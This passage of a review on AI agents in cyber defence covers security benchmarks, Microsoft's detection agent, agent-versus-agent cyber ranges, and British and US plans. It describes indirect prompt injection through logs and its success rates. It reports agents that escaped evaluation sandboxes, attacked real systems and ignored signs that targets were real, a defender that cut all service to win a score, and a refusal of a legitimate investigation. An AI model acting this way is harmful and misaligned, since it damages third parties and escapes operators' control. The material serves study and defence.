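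If an analyst needs ten minutes per alert, checking only the alerts the agent flags takes about 46 hours a day, compared with 167 hours for all of them. The agent is therefore useful as a filter, provided the team accepts missing about three attacks every ten days. But if it isolated a machine every time it flagged an alert, it could disrupt more than 260 healthy machines a day.

The same calculation for four models in SIABENCH gives very different workloads:

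| Agent | Harmless alerts flagged in the test | False accusations a day | Attacks missed in ten days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 of 80 | 0 | 5 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 7 of 80 | 87 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 12 of 80 | 149 | 7 |
| Amazon's agent | 85 of 319 | 264 | 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 34 of 80 | 421 | 15 |

GPT-5 judged all 80 harmless alerts correctly, but 80 alerts are too few to rule out an error rate of several per cent. An agent that wrongly flags 3.7 per cent of harmless alerts would still have about a 5 per cent chance of getting all 80 right, and at 1,000 harmless alerts a day it would wrongly flag 37. The row for Amazon's agent comes from a different test, SIR-Bench, which may be harder because its harmless cases were designed to resemble attacks. In SIABENCH, the test used for GPT-5, a false alert can come with a recording that contains only harmless traffic.

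A combined score can hide false accusations. Begimher and colleagues combine the share of attacks detected, D, and the share of harmless alerts dismissed, R, as

F = 10DR / (9R + D)

(They print the formula with D and R swapped in the denominator, but their result fits this version.) The formula gives detection nine times the weight because a missed attack does more harm than a wasted check. Amazon's agent scores about 0.94. If it dismissed only half of the harmless alerts, its false accusations would nearly double, but its score would fall only to 0.89. That weighting may suit an agent that advises analysts, but it is a poor way to judge one that can shut machines down.

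### Correct answers without evidence

An agent can also be right for bad reasons. It might have learned that alerts about stolen credentials are usually real, or it might remember the answer from its training data. Kassianik and colleagues tested for memory by giving models the BOTS v1 questions without the logs or any other tools. The competition dates from 2017 and its answers are public:

| Model | With logs and tools, per cent | Question only, per cent |
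|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.9 | 50.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4 | 50.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4 | 14.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.7 | 13.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0 | 54.9 |

Claude Fable 5 scored lower than Claude Opus 4.8 in the full test, but its result is better evidence of investigative skill because Fable 5 could answer very little without the logs. For 23 of the 31 questions, the full test also gave agents the answers to earlier questions, which a real investigator would not have. Without the logs, these answers raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 50.5 to 77.2 per cent.

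Jajodia and colleagues tried to keep models from recalling answers by rewording the scenarios and renaming files. They also tested GPT-5 on four exercises published after its training data ended. It answered 17 of 20 questions correctly, about the same rate as in the main test, so memory probably explains little of its score.

SIR-Bench requires the agent to justify its verdict. The judge, a language model, assumes there was no security activity unless the agent presents concrete evidence beyond the alert. This guards against unsupported accusations, but it protects less against an agent that dismisses an alert without investigating, since that verdict matches the judge's starting assumption.

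### Spending more on an investigation

More searching does not reliably lead to a better diagnosis. DeepSeek v4 Flash made 4,450 tool calls on BOTS v1 and scored 73.0 per cent, while Claude Opus 4.8 made 603 and scored 93.9 per cent. Doubling DeepSeek's spending limit to $4.20 per question raised its score by less than one point. Kassianik and colleagues found that the extra money often paid for more searches after the agent had missed the important evidence.

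Raising the spending limit from $0.80 to $2.10 per challenge improved Claude Opus 4.8's score by 18.8 points in the hacking challenges, while the same increase improved its score on BOTS v1 by 2.6 points. Claude Opus 4.8 already scored 91.3 per cent on BOTS v1 with the lower limit and had little room to improve, so the difference is weak evidence that attackers benefit more from extra computing than defenders do. GPT-5.5 gained more in defence (6.9 points) than in attack (2.6 points).

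### Remedies that leave the attacker in place

Every model in SecRespond scored lower for planning than for detection. GPT-5.5 had the largest gap, with 70.7 per cent for detection and 36.0 for planning. The models usually chose the right first step, such as stopping a malicious process, but their plans often omitted changing stolen passwords, blocking the attacker's outgoing connection or checking that the server's normal services still worked. For persistence, even the best model scored 49.4 per cent for planning.

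In another case, the attacker breaks out of a container and takes over the server. Many plans removed the miner but left an ordinary user account with permissions equivalent to root, so the attacker could take over the server again.

Claude Opus 4.7 refused to investigate one of the ten servers, which a worm had infected, and Wang and colleagues left that case out of its average. For an organisation that relies on the agent, a refusal is a failed investigation. Scoring the refusal as zero would lower the model's mean score for detection and planning from 72.4 per cent to about 65 per cent, and its rank from first to seventh.

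Better instructions raised the agents' scores considerably. Wang and colleagues wrote general routines for investigation and repair, based on a product that Alibaba uses for customers' incidents, and added them to the agents' instructions. The routines contained no answers to the test cases. GPT-5.4's planning score on the cryptocurrency case rose from 26 to 83 per cent. For persistence across all cases, Claude Opus 4.7's detection score rose from 68 to 88 per cent and its planning score from 49 to 75 per cent.

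Some of this gain may come from better reports instead of better investigations, because the routines included report templates and the graders reward plans that mention verification. Routines can also narrow a search. GLM-5.1's detection score fell by 12 points on one server and 11 on another, probably because it stopped after checking the places listed in the routine.

Jajodia and colleagues also raised GPT-5's score on traffic recordings from 74.7 to 88.4 per cent by having it answer questions one at a time instead of all together. Both teams changed the instructions or the agent's design by hand, without an automatic prompt search. SIABENCH, SecRespond and the BOTS comparison tested general-purpose models, so they do not measure how much fine-tuning would add.

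### The graders and the age of the models

In SecRespond, three language models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro) scored every report, and Wang and colleagues averaged the results. Each pair of judges gave the same score on 72 to 75 per cent of checkpoints. A human expert graded a sample of 60 checkpoints, with ten reports for each, and differed from the judges by only 0.15 points on average. All three judges were also among the models tested, though none noticeably favoured models from its own family.

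This is good evidence that the judges can apply the marking scheme, but weaker evidence that the repairs would work, because the judges read the plans and nobody carried them out. Judging a plan by reading it can be misleading, since many firewall rules in the digital-twin experiments looked correct but had no effect on the attack.

Begimher and colleagues matched an agent's findings to the expected ones using a formula that measures how many words two sentences share in the same order. They chose it over a language-model judge because people often disagreed with the judge's decisions, whereas the formula's results agreed with human graders' decisions 91.3 per cent of the time. However, the formula could match a sentence reporting that data was stolen with one reporting that it was not, because their wording is almost identical.

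Some of the tests are now too easy to distinguish between strong models. GPT-5 classified 98 per cent of the alerts correctly in the larger of SIABENCH's two sets, and GPT-5.6 Sol answered 97.8 per cent of the BOTS v1 questions correctly. Models scored lower on SIABENCH's investigations, but the newest models tested date from 2025, so the scores probably understate what current models can do. SecRespond was the hardest test for the models it covered, and none of them fully detected and repaired the problems on any server. The newest models it tested, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, have also since been replaced.

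The service behind a model's name can also change. After OpenAI verified the account used for testing, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the hacking challenges rose from 9.4 to 87.2 per cent, mostly because it had refused many of the challenges before verification. Its BOTS v1 score fell from 91.4 to 78.8. Kassianik and colleagues caution that other changes between the two runs may have contributed.

### Defending against a live attacker

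The four tests use evidence from attacks that are over. But in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026), one language-model agent attacked a practice network while another defended it. Claude Opus 4.6 was always the attacker, and the defender was either the same model or alias2-mini, a smaller security model that an organisation can run on its own computers.

The researchers hid flags on the machines of two networks and gave the attacker an hour to collect them. On the network of six machines, the attacker took all six flags when there was no defender. It still took four when a defender protected one web server, because another server had the same flaw. On the network of 30 machines, it took 20 flags without a defender. When a single defender controlled every machine, the attacker took no flags on either network. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the defender, this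 cost only $1.31 on the larger network. However, the defender stopped the attacker there by blocking traffic until every server was unreachable. The score did not count the loss of service, so the defender succeeded without having to find the attacker.

Two more realistic exercises allowed longer attacks. The defenders had a 30-minute head start, a map of the network and administrators' passwords:

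| Network | Defender | Machines taken | Length of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | None | 11 of 13 | 4 h 11 min |
| Company | Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 of 13 | 12 h 9 min |
| Company | alias2-mini | 11 of 13 | 4 h 45 min |
| Two linked organisations | None | All | About 48 h over several sessions |
| Two linked organisations | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 15 | 6 h 53 min |
| Two linked organisations | alias2-mini | 0 of 15 | 4 h 39 min |

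On the company network, Claude Opus 4.6 changed the administrators' passwords but left the monitoring system with its factory password. The monitoring system had recorded the commands that changed the passwords, so the attacker logged in to it with the factory password and read the new ones. The smaller model detected the attacker about ten times sooner but did not change the passwords. After four hours, it locked itself out by changing the login settings on its own machine.

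In the test with two linked organisations, the attacker failed against both defenders, but only Claude Opus 4.6 deserves credit for this. It detected the attack within 32 minutes and had blocked it 16 minutes later. The smaller model put its firewall rules on its own machine and monitored the wrong part of the network. According to Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, the attacker failed against the smaller model mainly because the network already had strong passwords and limits on login attempts.

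The contrast with undefended sessions is also weaker than the full takeover after 48 hours suggests. In separate undefended sessions of about 4 and 11 hours, attackers took over 3 and 8 machines, respectively, which are fairer figures to compare with the defended sessions. The researchers report only one run of each pairing of attacker and defender, so how often either defender would succeed is unknown.

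## Microsoft's threat-detection agent on customers' telemetry

The Dynamic Threat Detection Agent works on telemetry from real companies (the logs, alerts and measurements their networks produce). It is part of Security Copilot, Microsoft's AI service for security teams, and runs continuously for tens of thousands of organisations that monitor their networks with Microsoft Defender. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (Freitas and Gharib, 2026) describes the agent's design and reports results from 120 days of use. Freitas and Gharib both work for Microsoft and helped build the agent.

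The agent looks for parts of an attack that Defender's existing alerts have missed. Microsoft has a separate triage agent that decides which of those alerts are real.

### From an incident to a new alert

Nobody has to ask the agent to start. Every few minutes, a program picks out incidents, which are groups of related alerts, if they have a high priority score, involve an important machine or meet other fixed criteria. An intrusion that has not become part of an incident therefore gets no investigation. For each incident, the agent works through these steps:

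1. **Choosing data.** A language model reads a description of each table of telemetry in Defender and decides whether to query it and how far back to look. It chooses six tables for a typical incident.
2. **Following leads.** The program retrieves every record in those tables that mentions the incident's users, devices or addresses. The model picks new ones worth following, and the program repeats the search once. Freitas and Gharib found that a single search often missed later activity, while further searches added noise and cost.
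3. **Condensing.** The program groups repetitive records, which reduces the median incident from 3,456 rows to 887. It then adds information about unusual behaviour and known threats. The result is a timeline of the incident.
4. **Planning.** A planner proposes explanations for the activity, including harmless ones such as routine administration. It turns them into tasks that specify whom or what to check, the hypothesis, and the evidence that would support or weaken it.
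5. **Checking.** An executor searches the timeline for evidence on each task. It ignores the original alerts, because they could bias it towards finding an attack.
6. **Repeating.** The planner uses the evidence to set a second round of tasks, and the executor carries them out.
7. **Reporting.** If the evidence shows malicious activity that the original alerts did not cover, the agent writes a new alert.

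Suppose Defender has raised an alert about failed logins to an administrator's account. The planner might generate a question about whether someone was guessing the password or the administrator had mistyped it. The executor finds a successful login from an unfamiliar address, followed by a connection to a database server that was not in any of the alerts. In the second round, the planner can generate more questions about the account and about what happened on the server. If the answers indicate an intruder, the agent raises an alert about the server.

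The agent finishes collecting data before it begins to investigate. If a question in the second round depends on a log it did not collect, the agent cannot retrieve that log. Freitas and Gharib accepted this limit because fetching data during the investigation would tie up computing power and take longer.

### What the agent may do alone

The agent can select incidents, query telemetry and place an alert in the customer's queue without anyone's approval. It does not change the network. Each alert includes recommended actions for the security team, such as isolating a host or resetting a password, and Microsoft tells users to check these for accuracy. Freitas and Gharib use "autonomous" to describe the agent's investigations. They do not discuss whether customers have other software that acts on its alerts automatically.

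### How customers graded the alerts

Customers can mark an alert as correct or false in the Defender portal. Over the 120 days, when the agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Microsoft collected 1,088 grades from 208 organisations in 12 regions:

| Stage of the attack | Correct alerts | False alerts | Precision, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | 86 | 32 | 72.9 |
| Execution of malicious code | 159 | 38 | 80.7 |
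| After the compromise | 626 | 147 | 81.0 |
| All | 871 | 217 | 80.1 |

Initial access is the hardest stage because there is little evidence yet, and an intruder's first login can resemble an employee's unusual but legitimate one. Most false alerts came from ambiguous records, harmless administrative work or unclear grades.

A precision of 80 per cent is high for intrusion detection, compared with 3.5 per cent in the earlier example of 1,000 alerts a day. Microsoft's agent has an easier task because it investigates incidents that Defender has already ranked as important. Even at 80 per cent, if the agent isolated a machine each time it raised an alert, about one isolation in five would be a mistake.

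Customers probably graded only a small share of the agent's alerts. The agent raised alerts in about 15 per cent of the incidents it investigated. At that rate, about 13,500 of the 90,000 incidents on which Freitas and Gharib base their cost figures would have led to an alert. If those incidents come from the same period and regions as the graded alerts, customers graded fewer than one alert in ten. Analysts may be more likely to grade some kinds of alert than others, and the agent's own explanation may influence their judgement. No small group of customers dominates the sample, though, since the ten that graded most supplied 23 per cent of the grades. The 95 per cent confidence interval, from 77.6 to 82.3 per cent, treats every grade as independent, but grades from one organisation are likely to resemble each other, so the true uncertainty is larger.

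*Announcing public preview* (scottfreitas, 2026), a January post on Microsoft's blog, reported a precision above 85 per cent "in recent months", which is outside that interval. The two figures probably cover different periods. According to the post, Microsoft also uses customers' grades to adjust which incidents the agent investigates, which data it reads and what it asks. The later paper lists such continuous feedback as future work, so it is unclear how much the grades had already affected the agent.

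Microsoft's security experts separately reviewed 1,764 alerts to see whether they added anything to the original incident. They judged that 83.7 per cent revealed a missing stage of the attack and that 1.5 per cent were redundant or of little value. This review measured whether the alerts were new, not whether they were correct.

The only judgements from outside Microsoft are the customers' grades, which Microsoft collected and analysed. Security Point Break's *Microsoft Reveals Production Metrics for Defender's AI Hunter* (2026) repeats the paper's results without independently testing them, and notes that virtually no competitor has published comparable figures.

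### What planning and a newer model added

Customers cannot grade an alert that the agent failed to raise. To estimate how much it misses, Freitas and Gharib took ten complex incidents, such as ransomware attacks, and removed all the alerts for one stage of each attack. Experts then checked whether the agent could rediscover that stage from the remaining telemetry. The table gives averages over the three stages:

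| Version | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, judging each row of the timeline separately | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4.1, with planner and executor | Not reported | Not reported | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.4, with planner and executor | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.78 |

The best version missed about a third of the hidden activity, even though an average of ten other alerts from the same incident remained visible. It would probably find less in an attack that left fewer traces. Its precision was higher here than in customers' networks partly because these incidents were all serious attacks, whereas the live agent also investigates harmless events.

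Most of the newer model's advantage came from detecting activity after the compromise, where F1 rose from 0.54 to 0.80. The improvements in the other two stages, 0.04 and 0.08, were smaller than GPT-5.4's variation between runs. OpenAI has since replaced both models.

The planner and executor raised F1 by 0.26 over the simpler version, which never considered two rows together. This is encouraging for goal-based planning, but some of the gain may come from combining evidence. For example, a login and a later file transfer may each look normal and be suspicious only as a sequence. A single call to the model with the whole timeline might also combine evidence this way, but Freitas and Gharib did not test that version.

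Microsoft's researchers focused on controlling what the model returns. Each prompt has a fixed format for inputs and answers, a list of permitted values and a requirement to base conclusions on evidence. An ordinary program checks every answer and prompts the model again if the answer is invalid. If the model keeps failing, the program discards that task, piece of evidence or alert, so a faulty answer is more likely to cause a missed alert than an unsupported alert. In live use, 0.46 per cent of answers failed the format check. The researchers report no fine-tuning or automatic prompt search, but name fine-tuning on security work as a future direction.

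### Time and cost

The median job with a single incident takes 28 minutes. Across all jobs, collecting and condensing telemetry takes an average of 89 per cent of the running time, so a faster language model would help little. The agent is fast enough to find what other alerts have missed, but would be too slow if it had to stop ransomware.

The language model costs a median of $2.04 per incident, and 5 per cent of incidents cost more than $7.82. These figures leave out storage and other computing. Since only 15 per cent of investigations lead to an alert, the model costs at least

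$2.04 / 0.15 ≈ $14

for each incident with an alert, and probably more, because a few expensive investigations raise the average above the median.

By Microsoft's measurements, an organisation can have up to 232 incidents a day, and about half of all incidents are never resolved. Investigating all 232 at the median price would cost about $470 a day, a small sum compared with the salaries of the analysts needed for the same work. The system was also stable, and 0.38 per cent of more than 236,000 jobs still failed after retries.

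### Text that attackers can write

Any agent that reads telemetry will read some text that an attacker wrote, because monitoring systems record certain details exactly as outsiders supply them. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) notes that an accurate log carries this text to every program that reads it. Decoys can increase the exposure because some let visitors leave text.

This matters more for a language model than for a conventional detector. The University of Illinois' *The Hidden Cost of Prompt Injection Defense* (2026) explains that a language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one text, and may treat something in the material as a command. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection. A misled agent could overlook an attack, raise a false alarm or, if it has permission to act, damage the network it defends.

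Freitas and Gharib acknowledge that attackers may control some of the agent's inputs. They protect it with structured inputs, the checks on answers, and Azure's content filters. They report no test of these protections against planted text, and they list attackers who shape telemetry as a problem for future systems. The checks would reject a malformed answer, but a wrong answer in the correct format could pass. The agent's narrow role is a further safeguard, because the agent adds alerts and does not judge existing ones. If misled, it could miss the rest of an attack, but the original alerts would still be in the queue.

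### How often planted text misled agents

Shah (2026), in *LogJack*, tested eight models that read cloud logs and could run commands to fix problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran the command planted in the logs, while Llama 3.3 70B ran it most often, in 86.2 per cent of trials. Llama had been the best defender in the Cyberwheel simulator, but the attacker there planted no text, so a good score in that simulator is little evidence that a model will resist planted commands. When Shah told the models to report their findings without fixing anything, seven of the eight ran the command in fewer than 2 per cent of trials, but Llama still ran it in 30 per cent.

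Shah also found that Azure Prompt Shield, a Microsoft filter for such text, flagged only one of 32 test cases. This suggests that a filter alone is weak protection, though the test did not cover Microsoft's detection agent, which has other checks as well.

Combining protections works better. In *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026) misled three commercial models in an average of 83.4 per cent of attempts. Together, filtering the input, strengthening the instructions and checking the output cut successful attacks by 90.4 per cent, leaving a success rate of 8.4 per cent, which may still be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly.

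Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues (2026), in *NetInjectBench*, compared protections for agents that operate networks. In each scenario, a small language model received a legitimate task along with a ticket, alert or log, and chose one action. The test covered 80 attack scenarios with three models, or 240 cases in all:

| Protection | Unsafe actions, per cent |
|---|---|
| None | 82.5 |
| The best of three changes to the prompt | 18.3 |
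| A second model call that never sees the untrusted text | 10.0 |
| A ban on all configuration changes | 5.0 |
| A check against separate approval records | 0.0 |

The ban also blocked every legitimate change, whereas the check against approval records allowed all of them. The check is ordinary software outside the language model, so a misled model cannot bypass it as long as the attacker cannot alter the records. It suits planned maintenance better than incident response, since a defender who needs to isolate a machine immediately will seldom have an approval on file. It only controls actions, so it would not correct a false conclusion in a report.

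Limiting when a model may close an alert can similarly protect its conclusions. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* describes a simulated company in which Gemini models could close alerts they considered harmless. Even without planted text, the models closed every alert for 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that the system had detected. A simulated attacker then planted misleading text, with further attempts after each failure. Among attacks that the models had not already dismissed, it succeeded against Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in 56 per cent of cases within eight attempts, and against the stronger Gemini 4 in 17 per cent within four. These rates fell to 30 and 8 per cent when a model could close an alert only if its confidence was high and the calculated risk was below a limit.

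In the complete system in that study, a fixed policy sent the most serious alerts directly to analysts, so 80 per cent of the detected attacks reached them regardless of the model's output. Planted text did not hide any of the seven attacks tested against this system. Gemini 4 twice closed the alert that the attacker had targeted, but other alerts about the same attack remained. With only seven cases, the true rate at which planted text hides an attack could still be as high as about a third.

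### Whether tuning or planning helps

No published test appears to show that fine-tuning a defender on security tasks makes it harder to mislead with planted text. *Dynamic Reasoning* tested a fine-tuned model with 4 billion parameters, but on unfamiliar types of attack rather than planted text. After one pass through the training examples, the model wrongly closed 36 per cent of the alerts about those attacks. A second pass lowered this to 13 per cent, while reinforcement learning raised it to between 43 and 86 per cent. Fine-tuning also weakened the protection of a rule meant to hold back doubtful verdicts based on the model's confidence. The training answers all had a confidence of 0.9, and the model learned to give that figure every time, so the rule could no longer pick out the doubtful ones.

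Training can evidently affect a model's resistance to prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public contest in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts to mislead 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5 to 8.5 per cent and depended more on the model's family and training method than on its capability. The contest covered general-purpose agents and did not measure the effect of additional training for network defence.

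The evidence on separate planning is also indirect. In the *NetInjectBench* test, a second model call reduced unsafe actions, but it reviewed proposed actions rather than planning them. It also never saw the untrusted text, an advantage many planners lack. In Microsoft's agent, the planner and executor both work from the timeline, so separating them does not keep an attacker's text away from either.

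## British and American plans for agents in live networks

Microsoft's agent investigates on its own, but the customer's staff make every change to the network. In 2026, the British government and the US Army each announced plans for agents that would make such changes themselves. Neither appears to have published test results yet, but their plans show what the people responsible for large networks want from an agent before they let it act.

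### Britain's Cyber Shield

On 7 July 2026, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, set out a plan for a national defence system called Cyber Shield. According to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*, red agents would probe a network for weaknesses and blue agents would defend it in real time. Both would stay under the control of the organisation that owns the network. The NCSC's main reason for the plan is that attackers with AI can already cut reconnaissance and the search for vulnerabilities from weeks to minutes.

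Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* lists six functions that the system would need:

| Function | What it would involve |
|---|---|
| Reliable and explainable AI | Agents that users trust to make significant changes in real time |
| Federated agents | Agents that work for one organisation or for the whole country, and communicate securely |
| Automatic discovery and repair | Finding and fixing vulnerabilities faster than people can |
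| Shared insight | Using what one organisation's agents learn to detect and contain threats in another |
| National scanning | Checking important internet addresses for exposed weaknesses |
| National mitigation | Quick countermeasures across the country, such as blocking known malicious domains |

According to The Record, automated scanning of British networks already exists in some form, but fully autonomous repair does not. The NCSC acknowledges that some of the planned functions need significant research. It intends to start with network defenders in government and critical industries, and has given no timetable.

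Tuning and planning could help most with the first function, which Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* describes as AI that defenders can use confidently on live systems. Neither magazine's account includes a test for agents to pass. An agent's explanations alone would be weak grounds for confidence, since the CAGE 4 agent gave plausible reasons even when it had misread another defender's message.

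The British government has already tried frontier models on one part of the problem, finding vulnerabilities in its own public code. *When AI leaves the lab* describes weekly hackathons in which teams built their own tools around the models and kept the approaches that worked. It warns that a high benchmark score does not necessarily translate into finding and fixing real vulnerabilities. This work is less risky than a blue agent's, because searching a copy of the code cannot take a service down.

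Security specialists who spoke to Computer Weekly welcomed the plan but doubted that organisations could adopt it quickly. One from the security company Illumio said old equipment and slow patching would keep defence well below machine speed. Another from the training company Immersive asked who would act on the findings of a large-scale vulnerability scanner. A third from the testing company CybaVerse pointed out that many organisations are exposed through weak passwords and misconfigured systems, which a national network of agents would not necessarily fix.

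### The NCSC on why attackers can use AI more freely

In September, Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, explained in *One does not simply defend agentically* why defensive agents may be slow to arrive. He opens with the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are all technical and defenders' are all political. An attacker needs to find an exploit for a vulnerability or a way to avoid detection, while a defender often has to persuade other people first. *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers* (Heaton, 2026) repeats some of Chismon's examples, which include getting money to replace an ageing server, agreeing a time for patching, and getting approval for a firewall change when nobody is sure what it might break.

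Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, sets out the rest of the argument. Attackers get a clear signal of success when an exploit works or malware contacts its owner, and automated tools do well with such signals. Defensive work often has no clear point of success. Defenders also act on the live systems they are trying to protect, so a bad patch or firewall rule can cause the same disruption as an attack. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each action and answer for it, and that defenders therefore cannot use AI the way attackers can.

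The missing signal is also a problem for tuning, which needs a score or correct answers to learn from. Simulators can supply a score only because their designers assign penalties to outages and intrusions, and replaying an attack on a copy of the network may not reveal damage to users' work. Attackers have some of the same difficulty, because a failed exploit can expose them, but they can usually try again elsewhere and don't have to keep the target's services running.

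The organisational part of the argument applies more to some actions than others. Budgets and patching schedules mostly affect work done before an attack. During an attack, an organisation can save time by having approved some responses in advance, much as it already does with playbooks. For example, it might allow an agent to disconnect any office laptop that shows signs of ransomware. Advance approval is harder to arrange for a server that many departments depend on, because the consequences of disconnecting it vary from hour to hour.

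Chismon recommends judging each automated task by five things:

- **Reach:** how many systems it can affect
- **Impact:** how much harm a mistake could do
- **Criticality:** how important the affected systems are
- **Predictability:** how well the organisation can foresee what the agent will do
- **Reversibility:** how easily someone can undo the result

Martin names the five criteria, and the short definitions here are interpretations of them. The NCSC suggests starting with tasks such as summarising threat intelligence for analysts. According to Heaton, the NCSC favours agents that advise people instead of changing systems, that cover a limited set of systems and whose mistakes are easy to reverse.

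Chismon considers safe autonomous action an unsolved problem and tells organisations to keep improving their security by traditional means. This is compatible with Cyber Shield, a long-term programme. Chismon also promised a research agenda on AI for cyber defence, and in October the NCSC added a chapter on AI to its research problem book.

### The US Army's Project Griffin

The Army's plan grew out of an exercise at the Pentagon in spring 2026. Officials asked 14 or 15 technology companies (accounts differ) how to respond if an adversary launched thousands of autonomous cyberattacks at once. AFCEA's *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats* reports that the exercise produced about 20 ideas, which the Army narrowed to three. One became Project Griffin, which is meant to act on threats in Army networks as well as monitor them (Breaking Defense, 2026).

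In August, the Army invited companies to propose a system called the Intelligent Response and Orchestration Node, or IRON. According to Intelligence Community News' *Army seeks Project Griffin*, IRON would read alerts from the Army's many sensors, separate real threats from false positives and, when a threat crossed a set threshold, carry out a response such as isolating a host or blocking traffic. It would act through the Army's existing security tools and create or update a service ticket for every action.

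DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* describes further requirements:

- Administrators can set, change and audit the confidence thresholds that determine which responses the system may use.
- A master kill switch stops pending autonomous actions at the higher tiers within seconds.
- An undo function reverses the commands that the agents have triggered.
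- The system follows a zero-trust model, which assumes that the network is already compromised.
- The agents must not give attackers new ways in.
- The cost of tokens must not rise sharply once the pilot is over.

The commands fall into seven groups, ranging from temporary firewall blocks to patching vulnerabilities. An administrator can lift a temporary block in moments. Patching is much riskier because a patch may change how a program behaves or fail halfway through, and removing it may not restore the old state.

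Separating real threats from false positives may be the hardest requirement to meet, but neither account of the solicitation gives a maximum error rate. An undo function would help with each mistake, but someone might first have to find more than 260 wrongly isolated machines a day if the agent made errors at the same rate as Amazon's investigator.

The Army has also left open how independent IRON will be. The solicitation asks for an autonomous system. But Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber advisor, spoke of agents that respond "in conjunction with a human operator, or perhaps in the future, even autonomously", and said autonomy raises policy and legal questions.

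By 12 October, the Army had narrowed more than 100 submissions to two companies. Later that month, it named them as Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology, an IT services company. Harper (2026) reports in *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative* that their pilot is worth $2.6 million in total. World Wide Technology is working with another company, Crogl, to connect agents to the tools and data that cyber teams use. The announcement does not cover how the Army will measure success.

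### Agents already at work in Army networks

Army Cyber Command, which will run Griffin's system, already has its own agents. A task force of about ten people has been building them since April for particular jobs, such as host analyst or data engineer. According to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*, some of these agents search the military's network for threats every day.

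*ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*, an October report, describes how Army Cyber Command's agents start in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. People check their work and retrain them after mistakes, then gradually let them into the Army's network. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, plans to loosen the limits on the agents over time and said that so far none had strayed. The command has not published error rates, so outsiders cannot judge how well this works. Eubank also did not explain whether "retraining" means changing the models' weights or only their instructions.

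The command has deliberately avoided commercial frontier models, partly because of the cost of tokens, so the good results of Qwen3-32B and the fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter model are relevant to it. But the fine-tuned model depended on lookahead, so an organisation that saves money on the model may spend some of the savings on planning.

For now, people remain responsible for every risk. Eubank said in August that the command had not let any agent accept a risk on its own.

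### Faster attackers and agents that left their tests

The main argument for speed is how quickly attacking agents have improved. On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Both OpenAI models took over a simulated company network in every completed run without human help. The network had no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168 per run. No model had beaten the institute's smaller, weakly defended network until April.

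AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The network also had no active defenders, so AISI's result does not show how these models would fare against a capable one. In the practice networks that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues built, such a defender slowed or stopped the attacker. AISI's result still suggests that a defence that waits hours for a person could be too slow.

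British officials have responded with increasingly urgent warnings. The NCSC's *Cyber chief*, from November, predicts AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years and blames cheap technology for leaving organisations exposed. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, from December, argues that progress in frontier models changes the risk for every organisation. When Martin wrote in September, however, software makers were issuing patches at record rates but attacks had not risen comparably. Better models may also help defenders. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, written with the NCSC, discusses using them to harden systems and detect threats.

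The same kind of test also gives reason for caution. Martin reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations in mid-2026, mostly by simple means such as reusing exposed passwords or keys. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 agents that were supposed to be isolated had joined the attack.

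*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examined four cases involving Anthropic's own models. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that the systems around them were real and continued their tasks.

In AISI's incident, a Claude model submitted malicious code to a real software project. AISI replayed the scenario for *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, but the model attacked no less often. *Cyber roundup*, from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), notes that AISI had not restricted the agents' access to the open internet, and that human review helped limit the damage.

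These agents were trying to attack, but defending agents also need powerful permissions, and one that can isolate a server can also cut off its users. The incidents suggest that organisations should enforce an agent's limits outside the model, because an instruction in the prompt may describe the situation wrongly, as it did in Anthropic's tests, or fail to change what the agent does.

### Official guidance and actual use

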